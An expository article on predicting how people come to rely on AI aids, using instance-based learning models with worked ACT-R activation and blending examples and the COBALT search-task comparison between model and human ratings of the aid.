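# Predicting Human Reliance on AI with Instance-Based Learning and Related Cognitive Models

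## What trust, reliance and miscalibration mean, and why performance shows trouble late

People who work with an automated or AI system often have to decide, case by case, whether to use its help. A doctor can accept or overrule a program's reading of a scan, and a driver can follow or ignore a navigation system. They rarely know in advance how often the system errs, or on which cases, so they learn this by using it, and not always well. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two opposite mistakes. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

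In 2003, Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere set out instance-based learning, a theory of how people make repeated decisions. According to the theory, people recall similar past experiences and choose the option that the remembered outcomes favour. Researchers have since used it to build computer models that simulate how a person learns when to use an aid, meaning any automated or AI system whose help the person can accept or reject. The aim is to predict the person's next choice from past outcomes. This requires a precise definition of what the model should predict, because "trusting the AI" can mean several things in everyday use.

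### Four quantities that can move apart

The aid's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right, either overall or for one type of case. Trust is the person's attitude or expectation about how well the aid will perform. Reliance is the observable act of using the aid or following its advice. The accuracy of person and aid together depends on the person's own skill, the aid, and when the person uses it.

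Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, an act, because many things can come between them. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A person may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Reliance is also distinct from accuracy, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, which works out the formal relation between the two, criticizes researchers for often conflating them.

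Miscalibration is a gap between how reliable a person expects the aid to be and how reliable it is. A single overall figure can hide this gap. In an invented example, an aid is right in 95% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, and unusual cases make up 5% of the work, so its overall reliability is 92.25%. Someone who expects it to be right about 92% of the time, whatever the case, is accurate on average but overestimates it by 52 points on unusual cases. This person's trust has low functional specificity, Lee and See's term for the degree to which trust follows the capabilities of particular functions or modes of a system instead of the system as a whole. They also define temporal specificity, how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, and resolution, how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability.

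### How use and belief feed each other

Lee and See describe a feedback loop in which a person's beliefs about an aid shape their trust in it, trust helps form an intention to use it, use produces outcomes, and the outcomes revise the beliefs. People seldom use an aid they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and have little reason to trust it more. They may monitor an aid less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Distrust is hardest to correct when the automation carries out actions, as a pump controller does, because an operator who has gone back to manual control cannot watch it work at all. Two people who start with slightly different levels of trust may therefore end up with one using the aid constantly and the other never using it. The loop is a conceptual model built to organise earlier experiments, and it does not quantify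 how much one failure should change the next decision, which the learning models are meant to do.

As the invented example shows, raw outcomes may give a person little help in judging when to follow the aid. In 100 decisions, someone who always follows it will make, on average, 4.75 errors on routine cases and 3 on unusual ones. Most of the errors this person sees come from routine cases, where following the aid was right. The person has a reason to change only if they remember the two kinds of case separately and compare the errors with the number of cases of each kind.

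### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means using the aid where the person would do better without it, and under-reliance means not using it where it would have helped. Both definitions depend on how well the person would do alone. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) makes this comparison by sorting AI advice into better than, similar to or worse than the answer the human would have reached unaided. In the example, following the aid on unusual cases is over-reliance, because the aid is right in 40% of them and the person alone in 80%. Refusing the aid on routine cases would be under-reliance. If the person alone were right in only 30% of unusual cases, following the aid on them would be sensible.

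Nobody observes the answer a person would have given without the AI's advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that without a measure of unaided performance, a researcher cannot separate reliance from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. Most experimenters therefore ask for a first answer, show the advice, and then allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Where there is no first answer, researchers can use a control group instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for some of its data, inferring how often people accepted advice from the difference between the average decisions of people with and without the AI. This works for a group, but it cannot show what a particular person would have done on a particular case, which a model of an individual has to predict.

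### What PPP and NPP count

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the person goes along with the aid. It doesn't measure whether the person was right to do so. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues (2020) instead sorted every decision by what the person chose and whether the aid was reliable on that trial, then calculated two measures used to evaluate diagnostic tests.

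| | Aid reliable | Aid unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Person chose the aid | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Person did not choose the aid | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Positive predictive power (PPP) is the share of a person's choices to use the aid in which the aid was reliable. Negative predictive power (NPP) is the share of their choices not to use it in which it was unreliable.

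$$PPP = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad NPP = \frac{TN}{TN + FN}$$

Two people can use an aid equally often and still have different PPP and NPP scores. Suppose each makes 100 decisions with an aid that is reliable on 70 of them, and each uses it 70 times. One uses it on exactly the 70 reliable trials and scores 100% on both measures. The other chooses without regard to the circumstances. On average, 49 of that person's 70 uses will fall on reliable trials, for a PPP of 70%, and 9 of the 30 refusals will fall on unreliable ones, for an NPP of 30%.

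Signal detection theory offers two more familiar measures: sensitivity, or d′, which is how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before acting. Blaha and colleagues preferred PPP and NPP because these take account of how common reliable and unreliable trials are, which they regard as a core part of calibration. But this means a drop in PPP does not by itself show that a person's behaviour has changed. If the aid's reliability falls, the PPP of someone who always uses it falls by the same amount.

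Neither measure includes the person's own ability. Blaha and colleagues could leave it out because the alternative to the aid in their search experiment was a slower cue that was always right. In the example with routine and unusual cases, the alternative is a person who is right 80% of the time. Following the aid only on routine cases is better than always following it, but gives a PPP of 95% and an NPP of just 60%, because the aid would have been right in 40% of the cases refused. Read alone, that 60% can look like a fault. Always following the aid gives a PPP of 92.25% and no NPP, because the person never refuses it. The two measures describe when a person uses an aid, but don't show whether the person should have used it.

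### The disagreement over appropriate reliance

Researchers disagree on how to answer that further question. Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 studies into three groups. Ten take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice. Under this view, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Another ten follow a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues and also look at the person's first answer. The remaining two follow Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

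These schemes give the same behaviour different names. Suppose a person starts with the wrong answer, receives correct advice and switches. This is appropriate reliance on the traditional view, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and "beneficial over-reliance" in Cabitza's. Now suppose the person and the aid both start wrong and the person stays wrong. This counts as over-reliance on the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that they do so because, when the first answer and the advice coincide, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or just held the same opinion.

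Schemmer and colleagues compute two rates from the remaining cases, in which the person and the AI initially disagree. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their answer. *Beyond AI advice* likewise counts acceptance of correct and of incorrect advice only where there is initial disagreement. Raees and Papangelis want the field to settle on a common set of measures. They point out that the most popular measure, final-decision accuracy (reported by 16 of the studies), does not show whether reliance was appropriate, and that agreement and switching rates do not either.

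Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to the usual definition in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When a human-AI team beats the human alone but loses to the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that the human relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who count errors in the usual way often attribute most of the loss to accepting bad advice, which they label over-reliance. Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare it with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best use of it. They then divide the lost performance into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong occasions.

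In the invented example, suppose that each case has two possible answers and that the person and the aid err independently. They will then disagree on about 25 cases in 100, and an ideal decision-maker who can recognise an unusual case would follow the aid in 89% of those disagreements. A person who follows the aid in all of them over-relies and has an accuracy of 92.25%. A person who follows it in a random 89% of them has the right level of reliance but an accuracy of only about 90.9%, so in this example, relying on the aid less without learning which cases are unusual lowers accuracy.

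All these definitions are hard to apply to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, because an answer may be partly right and a conversation has no single point at which the person accepts the advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining over-reliance by results, as relying on the model and not getting the desired outcome. This definition is practical, but it leaves out how well the person would have done alone. A person who follows the model on a routine case and is unlucky has over-relied by this standard, even though rejecting the advice would have been more likely to turn out badly.

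Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reject the shared premise. They argue that calibrating trust presupposes that somebody knows which outputs are correct, that the standard of judgement does not change, and that the options and goals are fixed. They imagine a hiker whose decision tool correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and suffers a head injury. The advice was reliable and the hiker followed it, but this does not establish whether the decision was good. They say the framework of Guo and colleagues works only when the decision problem is already settled.

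Benk and Sokol's objection seems right about many real uses of AI, but it matters much less for predicting reliance in tasks with a known right answer. A model that learns from successes and failures needs feedback on which was which, so it is already limited to such tasks. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful there. Their argument does count against applying results from these tasks to open-ended advice.

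### Why accuracy is slow to show a bad pattern

Even where everyone agrees on the right answers, accuracy is a poor alarm. The invented example gives these long-run figures for the two policies:

| Share of unusual cases | Person alone | Always follows the aid | Follows on routine cases only | Gap between the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 92.25% | 94.25% | 2 points |
| 30% | 80% | 78.5% | 90.5% | 12 points |

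In the first row, always following looks like a success, since it beats working alone by more than 12 points. What it gives away is two correct decisions in every 100, and chance easily swamps two decisions. If one person follows each policy for 100 decisions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9225 \times 0.0775 + 0.9425 \times 0.0575}{100}} \approx 0.035,$$

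or 3.5 points, nearly twice the gap itself. In about one such comparison in three, the person with the worse policy will score as well as the other or better. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an observer would need roughly 2,500 decisions from each person.

The reliance pattern, by contrast, was wrong from the first unusual case. After five unusual cases, a record of choices sorted by type of case would show that the user had followed the aid every time. Such a record helps only an observer who already knows, for instance from test data, that the aid does badly on unusual cases, because five outcomes are too few to establish a reliability of 40%.

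*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) provides evidence from human participants that similar scores can hide different behaviour. It compares AI tools that recommend an answer with tools that help users weigh hypotheses. Overall accuracy was similar, but the tools that recommended an answer made users more willing to accept one on less evidence, and expertise in the subject did not prevent this. The study compared the designs at only one time, so it does not show that those users would later have done worse.

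In the example, the hidden fault becomes visible when the work changes, even if the person and the aid stay the same. Once unusual cases make up more than about 27% of the work, always following the aid is worse than having no aid. At 30%, the accuracy of a person who always follows it has dropped from 92.25% to 78.5%. A supervisor who watches only accuracy would need about 100 decisions from before the change and 100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a drop. Over the second 100 decisions, the person makes on average 12 more errors than someone who follows the aid selectively. A forecast of reliance is useful to the extent that its warning comes before those errors, and its lead time is the number of decisions between the warning and the errors.

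## How an instance-based learning model decides whether to use an aid

Instance-based learning began as an account of how people learn to run systems that keep changing as they work. Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003), in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*, built a computer model of people operating a simulated water purification plant and compared its performance with that of real people. According to the theory, newcomers begin with rules of thumb and gradually replace them with remembered cases. Each case, or instance, holds a situation, the decision the person made, and how good the result was. People correct the stored cases when they receive feedback.

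Gonzalez and Dutt (2011), in *Instance-Based Learning*, applied a pared-down version of the model to a much simpler task, in which people choose between two buttons with unknown payoffs. In one problem, one button always pays $3, and the other pays $32 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of $3.20. About 48% of people chose the riskier button when experimenters described the odds to them, but only 20 to 24% did when they had to learn the odds by pressing the buttons. People seem to give a rare outcome less weight when they learn about it from experience. With an aid that is usually right, the rare outcome is a failure, so someone who learns about the aid only by using it may give its failures too little weight.

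Gonzalez and Dutt report that their one model predicted choices in the button task better than the winners of a modelling tournament, which were each built for a single version of the task. Their model also reproduced how often people switched between buttons.

### What comes from ACT-R, and what machine learning means by the same name

Instance-based learning borrows equations from ACT-R, a general computer model of human cognition with separate parts for perception, memory, goals and action. ACT-R gives every memory an activation, a number for how available it is, which represents the logarithm of the odds that the memory will be useful at that moment. The borrowed equations calculate activation, allow for imperfect matches, and blend several memories into one answer. Gonzalez (2023), in *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents*, traces blending to a 1999 model of mental arithmetic by Lebiere.

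A modeller can use these equations without the rest of ACT-R. PyIBL, a Python package from Gonzalez's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, runs on a partial copy of ACT-R's long-term memory, as described in *Internals*, the mathematical chapter of its manual. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, instead built their model of reliance inside ACT-R itself. The memory equations are essentially the same in PyIBL and ACT-R.

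In machine learning, "instance-based learning" covers methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, in which a program stores its training examples and labels a new case by the most similar ones. The cognitive model also keeps individual cases instead of reducing them to a general rule. But a nearest-neighbour classifier is meant to be accurate, so there is ordinarily no reason to drop a sound example just because it is old. A model of reliance has to make the same mistakes as people, so it should include forgetting and haphazard recall. Gonzalez argues that human-like models in general should reproduce people's limits and errors, so that a designer can predict when someone is about to make a mistake.

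Some researchers now also use the psychological theory for machine learning. *AIBL* (Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell, 2026) keeps the theory's activation and blending but replaces hand-picked features with measures of similarity learned by a neural network. This raised accuracy on tasks such as text classification by 6 to 17 percentage points over versions with hand-picked features. Accuracy here means correct answers, so the gain is not evidence that the improved model behaves more like a person.

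### From five outcomes to an expectation

Suppose a person has used an aid on five trials and must now decide whether to use it on the sixth. The aid was right on the first four trials and wrong on the fifth. If we count a correct answer as 1 and an error as 0, the expected outcome of using the aid equals its expected reliability. We first assume that nothing distinguishes one case from another.

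The calculation starts from the stored instances. According to PyIBL's *Reference*, the guide to the package's commands, each outcome either creates an instance or reinforces an identical existing one. Five trials therefore leave two instances: "used the aid, and it was right," with four dates attached, and "used the aid, and it was wrong," with one.

Each instance then receives an activation:

$$A_i = \ln\left(\sum_{t'} (t - t')^{-d}\right) + M_i + \varepsilon_i$$

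Here $i$ labels the instance and $t$ is the present trial. The sum runs over every earlier trial $t'$ on which the person had that experience. The decay parameter $d$ sets how fast experiences fade. $M_i$ is a penalty for dissimilarity and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise; both are zero in this first calculation.

At a decay of 0.5, an experience from $k$ trials ago contributes $1/\sqrt{k}$ to the sum. The successes are five, four, three and two trials old, and the failure is one trial old:

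$$A_{\text{right}} = \ln\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt5} + \frac{1}{\sqrt4} + \frac{1}{\sqrt3} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) = \ln 2.232 = 0.803 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \ln 1 = 0$$

The failure contributes more than any single success, but the four successes together outweigh it.

The next formula turns activations into retrieval probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{A_j/\tau}}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all the instances that belong to the same option, here using the aid. The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the most active memories dominate the rest, and a lower temperature makes them dominate more. PyIBL sets it by default to the noise parameter times the square root of 2. With the package's default noise of 0.25, that is about 0.354, which gives

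$$P_{\text{right}} = \frac{e^{0.803/0.354}}{e^{0.803/0.354} + e^{0}} = \frac{9.68}{10.68} = 0.906$$

Blending multiplies each remembered outcome $u_i$ by its retrieval probability and adds up the results. For option $k$, the blended value is

$$V_k = \sum_i P_i u_i = 0.906 \times 1 + 0.094 \times 0 \approx 0.91$$

At this step, the model combines all the memories, weighting each by its retrieval probability. Despite the name, it does not retrieve one memory at random. Lebiere and colleagues instead write blending as a search for the value with the smallest total squared dissimilarity to the remembered outcomes, weighted by the same probabilities. When the outcomes are numerical and the similarity measure is linear, that value is the same weighted average.

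The model runs the same calculation for the alternative and picks the option with the higher blended value. If the person's memories of working alone average 0.80, it predicts that the person will use the aid on trial six. Outcomes can also be measured in time rather than correctness. In the search task that Lebiere and colleagues modelled, the model chose between a fast automated cue and a slower human one by picking the cue with the lower expected search time.

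Not all modellers use this choice rule. Gonzalez and Dutt add inertia, a fixed probability of repeating the previous choice without consulting memory. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (Malloy, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) turns the blended values into choice probabilities, so the better option is more likely to be chosen but not certain. Either change can make a simulated person over-rely or under-rely on the aid even when their expectations are accurate. When a model's choices differ from a person's, the cause may therefore be the choice rule rather than the account of memory.

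Finally, the model stores the result of trial six in memory with the time it occurred. Expected reliability then rises from 0.91 to 0.98 for trial seven if the aid was right, or falls to 0.59 if it was wrong. Lee and See's feedback loop does not specify how much one failure should change the next decision, but the equations here can be used to calculate it. The effect depends on the aid's earlier record. At the same settings, a single failure after 50 straight successes leaves expected reliability at 0.999.

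### Why order matters, and why both figures exceed 0.80

If the failure comes on the first trial instead, followed by the four successes, it is five trials old and contributes only 0.447, while the successes contribute 2.784. The expected reliability is then 0.99, compared with 0.91 when the failure came last, although the aid was right on 80% of trials in both orders.

Order matters because each experience contributes less as it ages. A failure on the latest trial should therefore pull the expectation below the observed rate of 0.80, but the temperature, $\tau$, raises it to 0.91. Dividing a logarithm by $\tau$ before taking the exponential is the same as raising the original sum to the power $1/\tau$, and this exponent is 2.83 when $\tau$ is 0.354. When the failure came last, this step increases the ratio of the successes' weight to the failure's from 2.23:1 to 9.7:1. When the failure came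 first, the ratio increases from 6.2:1 to 176:1.

At a temperature of 1 the power is 1 and the ratios stay as they were. The expected reliability is then the share of the total contributed by the successes:

$$\frac{2.232}{2.232 + 1} = 0.69 \text{ (failure last)} \qquad \frac{2.784}{2.784 + 0.447} = 0.86 \text{ (failure first)}$$

These figures lie on either side of 0.80, as expected if only recency affected them. Averaged over the five possible positions of the failure, the expected reliability is exactly 0.80 at temperature 1 and 0.97 at the lower temperature. A low temperature therefore makes the model give a rare outcome less weight than its frequency warrants, which is the tendency Gonzalez and Dutt set out to explain.

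The 0.91 also depends on the four successes sharing one instance. Suppose the model records a detail that never repeats exactly, such as how many minutes old the data are, and the differences are too small to affect similarity. Each trial then has its own instance. At a temperature of 0.354, the failure is weighed against four separate, weaker memories, and the expected reliability drops from 0.91 to 0.45 if the failure came last, but only from 0.99 to 0.94 if it came first. At a temperature of 1, separate storage makes no difference. Adding an irrelevant detail to the instances can therefore halve the expected reliability without changing any outcome, which seems a good reason to report the temperature and the format of the instances along with any result.

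Expected reliability also changes while the person is not using the aid. At temperature 1, if the person stops using it after the late failure, expected reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.79 over the next 20 trials. By then the failure is 21 trials old and the latest success is 22, so the difference in age has little effect. A delta rule, which moves one running estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome, would leave the expectation unchanged while the aid was not in use.

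### Adding the similarity of the present case

Cases usually do differ, and the term $M_i$ lowers an instance's activation the less it resembles the case at hand:

$$M_i = \mu \sum_j \omega_j (S_{ij} - 1)$$

The sum is over the situation's recorded features $j$. $S_{ij}$ is how similar the feature's present value is to its value in instance $i$, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The weight $\omega_j$ reflects how much the feature matters, and the mismatch penalty $\mu$ scales the whole deduction, which is zero for a perfect match. Lebiere and colleagues measure similarity from 0 down to −1 instead, which produces the same deductions. They call the activation left after the deduction a match score.

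Suppose that, of the same five outcomes, the four successes came on routine cases and the final failure came on an unusual one. Suppose also that the two kinds of case have nothing in common and that the mismatch penalty is 1, the value Lebiere and colleagues use. If the next case is routine, the memory of the failure loses 1 from its activation, and the expected reliability is 0.99. If the next case is unusual, the memories of the successes each lose 1, and the expected reliability is 0.36. Without the penalty, it would be 0.91 for both kinds of case. The mismatch penalty therefore controls how much a simulated person's expectations depend on the type of case, which Lee and See call functional specificity.

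If partial matching is switched off in PyIBL, the model uses only exact matches. A single failure would then reduce the expectation for unusual cases to 0, however well the aid had done on routine ones. With partial matching on, a memory with a similarity of 0.5 counts about a quarter as much as a perfect match at a temperature of 0.354, and about 60% as much at a temperature of 1. So the temperature affects both how selective the model is and how it treats rare outcomes.

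This part of the theory has weaker support than the activation equation. Gonzalez counts recognition, the matching of present to past situations, and the handling of feedback as the theory's two least developed steps. Models often use a simple linear distance for each feature, and she wants researchers to test whether that distance and the feature weights match how people judge similarity. The features a person attends to may also change with practice. Classic studies suggest that experts rely on a few features, while novices search through many. Gonzalez and Quesada (2003), in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, proposed that people may struggle with complex, changing tasks because they fail to distinguish familiar classes of situation. A fixed list of features leaves out that kind of learning. The modeller chooses the list, so a person who has noticed something that isn't on it will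 appear inconsistent under the model.

Another difficulty arises with cases unlike anything in memory. If a new case is equally dissimilar to every stored instance, every activation falls by the same amount, and the deduction cancels out of the retrieval probabilities. In the five-outcome example, the expected reliability on such a case is the general figure of 0.91, as though the person had seen it many times before. Poovendran and colleagues describe this as forcing a fit to the nearest available cases, and their program keeps weakly matched cases separate until similar ones recur. Some people may well carry their expectations over to new cases in this way, but the standard equations predict that everyone does, whether or not they notice that the case is new.

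### Noise, and the disagreement over settings

With the noise at zero, a given history almost always leads to the same choice. People are less regular, and the noise term is there to imitate this:

$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{1 - \xi_i}{\xi_i}\right)$$

The program draws $\xi_i$ at random between 0 and 1 each time it computes an activation, and the parameter $\sigma$ sets the size of the resulting noise. The figure of 0.91 assumes zero noise. In repeated simulations with the same history and $\sigma$ at 0.25, the expected reliability would be below 0.5 about one time in ten.

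Noise makes the prediction a probability. Suppose the person treats their own accuracy as a fixed 0.80 and uses the aid whenever its expected reliability is higher. With a noise of 0.25, the probability of using the aid on trial six is:

| Temperature | Failure last | Failure first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.354 | 70% | 98% |
| 1 | 17% | 77% |

For the person whose latest experience was a failure, changing the temperature changes the prediction from probable use to probable refusal. The two settings would be easy to tell apart in data from people in exactly this position, but this is harder in a long record of mixed outcomes, where a different decay, noise or choice rule may produce much the same behaviour.

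Published descriptions disagree on the usual values for decay and noise. PyIBL defaults to a decay of 0.5 (typically about 0.1 to 2.0) and a noise of 0.25 (typically about 0.2 to 0.8). According to its manual, modellers often set the temperature to 1 instead of deriving it from the noise. Lebiere and colleagues describe a noise of 0.25 as the ACT-R default, but Gonzalez and Dutt write that ACT-R has no default for noise and that the mean noise across many ACT-R studies is 0.45. Malloy and colleagues give the reverse of PyIBL's values, a noise of 0.5 and a decay of 0.25, and call these the defaults from earlier studies of human behaviour.

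The table shows the expected reliability on trial six for the same outcomes under these settings, with the noise draw set to zero. In the last row, the temperature is again the noise parameter times the square root of 2.

| Settings | Failure last | Failure first |
|---|---|---|
| Decay 0.5, temperature 0.354, repeated outcomes share an instance | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Decay 0.5, temperature 0.354, one instance per trial | 0.45 | 0.94 |
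| Decay 0.5, temperature 1 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Decay 0.25, temperature 0.707, repeated outcomes share an instance | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Calling a model's parameters "defaults" therefore does not determine what it predicts. Default values do protect against tuning, since a modeller who takes them from earlier work has not adjusted them to the people whose behaviour the model is meant to predict. Researchers can also estimate the parameters from one person's choices.

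### Starting instances

On the first trial, the model has no experiences to blend. PyIBL stops with an error if an option has no matching instance and the modeller has supplied no starting value. Modellers usually avoid this by putting a few instances into memory beforehand.

Gonzalez and Dutt gave each button a starting instance worth +30, an arbitrary number higher than any payoff in most of the problems. Both buttons look attractive at first, so the model tries both. The outcome of +30 never occurs, so nothing reinforces these instances and they fade. Lebiere and colleagues used three starting instances to cover a range of outcomes. They paired the most favourable information about the aid with a fast success, the least favourable with a slow failure, and middling information with a choice of the human assistant. They argue that people could have formed such memories from the instructions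 or a few practice trials.

In a model of reliance, the starting instances represent what the person believes about the aid before using it, and that belief can still affect choices after several outcomes. Suppose two people have to use the aid for the same five trials, in which it succeeds four times and then fails, and each begins with one imagined experience dated just before trial one. At a temperature of 0.354, the person who began with an imagined success expects a reliability of 0.94 on trial six, while the person who began with an imagined failure expects 0.79. If both are right 80% of the time when they work alone, the model predicts that only the person who imagined a success will keep using the aid.

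A low starting value can also stop learning. If the aid has a single starting instance worth 0.5, working alone has a fixed value of 0.80, and the simulated person chooses freely from the first trial, they will never try the aid. Noise in activation cannot change this, because the blended value of an option with only one instance is always that instance's outcome. This is an extreme form of the self-sustaining distrust in Lee and See's loop. A simulation can therefore produce persistent under-reliance from a starting value that nobody has measured.

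### Trust as a reading of memory

None of the equations contains a variable for trust. Lebiere and colleagues hold that ordinary learning and memory are enough to calibrate trust, without a special mental mechanism. They compute a blended value for the aid's reliability without specifying any features of the situation, which gives them a figure comparable to a person's rating of the aid. The similarity term then drops out, so each experience with the aid is weighted only by its activation.

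In the example with routine and unusual cases, this general reading is 0.91, while the expectation for an unusual case is 0.36. A simulated person can therefore rate the aid highly overall and still refuse its help on the next case. Ratings and use can also differ because they depend on different outcomes. In the model of Lebiere and colleagues, the rating comes from remembered reliability and the choice of assistant from remembered search time. A simulated person can regard the aid as reliable and still choose the alternative because it is quicker. This fits the distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as an act, which the model produces without an added rule.

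Equating trust with expected reliability leaves out organisational influences, cultural differences and a person's general readiness to trust, all of which Lebiere and colleagues list among the things that shape trust in Lee and See's account. Two simulated people with the same settings, starting instances and outcomes will differ only by chance. To represent someone who distrusts an aid because a colleague got into trouble for following one, the modeller has to add that episode to the model's memory by hand and decide how much it weighs against direct experience.

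Even if the model's expected reliability closely matched people's ratings, that would not show that people reach their ratings by activation and blending, because other learning rules also produce an expected reliability. Gonzalez notes that researchers mostly test instance-based learning models by comparing simulated choices with human ones. She wants finer tests that examine which instances contributed to each decision, and how strongly.

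## Building the model for a task and comparing it with people

The memory equations are the same for every task, but the modeller must decide what an instance contains before simulating anybody: which features of the situation people notice, what they can choose between, and what they count as a good outcome. Researchers have done this for reliance using a visual search task called COBALT (Cognitive Behavioral Analytics Testbed). Fallon, Blaha and colleagues (2019), in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, used the task to study whether information about how an aid works adds to the user's workload, and presented one participant's data to demonstrate their measure. The results for all 16 participants come from Blaha and colleagues, who built an instance-based model of the task, and from Lebiere and colleagues, who reran that model and published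 more of the numbers.

### An instant aid and a slower one that never errs

COBALT participants move around an overhead drone image until they find a red circle. Before the image opens, they must choose one of two assistants, each of which shows an arrow meant to point to the target. The automated aid's arrow appears at once but is right on only 70% of trials and points to a random place on the rest. The human "Commander" provides an arrow that is always right but takes five seconds to appear. Participants can wait for it or start searching on their own.

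If a participant follows a wrong arrow to where it points, the arrow vanishes. They then have to search unaided or call the Commander and wait, which makes these the slowest trials. Participants therefore get feedback both from seeing the aid fail and from experiencing how long the search took, although nobody tells them the time.

Each trial also comes with transparency cues, information about when the aid is likely to be right. The aid fails whenever only one sensor has detected the target (the number runs from one to three) or the data are more than 24 hours old (the age runs from 1 to 36 hours). Participants saw these cues in four displays:

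| Display | Information shown |
|---|---|
| Age | Age of the data, in a sentence |
| Number | Number of sensors, in a sentence |
| Text | Both, in a sentence |
| Graphic | Both, as a group of circles: one per sensor, darker for older data |

With the Text or Graphic display, the cues fully determine whether the aid will fail. When only one cue is shown, a bad value still means the aid will fail, but the aid can also fail when the value is good, because the hidden cue may be bad. The aid's overall reliability was 70% with every display. Each of the 16 participants used all four displays in random order, completing 13 blocks of 11 trials with each display, or 143 trials per display and 572 in total.

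### What the model stores and what it knows at the start

In the model, the situation is the age of the data, the number of sensors, or both, depending on the display. The choice is between the aid and the Commander. The outcome consists of whether the aid was right and how long the whole search took.

The model picks the assistant with the shorter blended search time. It then blends that assistant's remembered reliability and follows the arrow only if the result predicts that the arrow is right.

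The model's three starting instances have these values:

| Cues | Choice | Arrow | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sensors, data 1 hour old | Aid | Right | 3 seconds |
| 1 sensor, data 36 hours old | Aid | Wrong | 15 seconds |
| 2 sensors, data of medium age | Commander | Right | 8 seconds |

Given these times, using an aid that is right with probability $p$ takes an average of $3p + 15(1-p)$ seconds. This is less than the Commander's 8 seconds when $p$ is above 7/12, or about 58%. An aid that is right 70% of the time is therefore worth using even for someone who ignores the cues. That person would average 6.6 seconds per trial, while someone who used both cues perfectly would average 4.5.

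The starting instances also give the model a fair amount of knowledge, because they associate fresh data and several sensors with success before the first trial. If similarity falls linearly across the range of ages, noise is zero and the temperature is 0.354, the model with the Age display would choose the aid on its first trial for any data up to 16 hours old. Experience then only has to move that limit towards 24 hours, because the model already treats old data as a bad sign. The 16 participants may well have learned as much from their instructions and practice trials, but the model assumes that they all learned the same thing.

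Lebiere and colleagues left the other settings at what they treat as ACT-R's defaults (a decay of 0.5, a noise of 0.25 and a mismatch penalty of 1) and did not adjust them to the participants' choices. They ran the model 20 times for each display, which gave them about as many simulated participants as real ones.

### Why people and the model both overrate the aid

After finishing with each display, participants estimated how often the aid had been right. The table compares their average estimates with the model's blended reliability when no cue was specified, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the model's positive predictive power (PPP), the proportion of times the aid was right when the model chose it.

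| Display | Human rating | Model's estimate | Model's PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.75 (0.14) | 0.77 (0.06) | 0.77 |
| Number | 0.74 (0.12) | 0.80 (0.16) | 0.79 |
| Text | 0.82 (0.11) | 0.80 (0.06) | 0.82 |
| Graphic | 0.80 (0.15) | 0.81 (0.07) | 0.82 |

Every rating and estimate is above the true figure of 0.70. Blaha and colleagues regard this overestimation as a human bias that the model reproduces, and they hope such models could help machines compensate for it.

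The match in ratings is weak evidence for activation and blending in particular. Anyone who uses the cues even moderately well will choose the aid mostly when conditions suit it, and will therefore see it succeed more than 70% of the time. The model's estimates are within 2 points of its PPP with every display, so they accurately reflect its experience, but a plain count of successes would do the same. On average, the PPP figures and the model's estimates are equally close to the human ratings, each differing from them by between 2 and 3 points.

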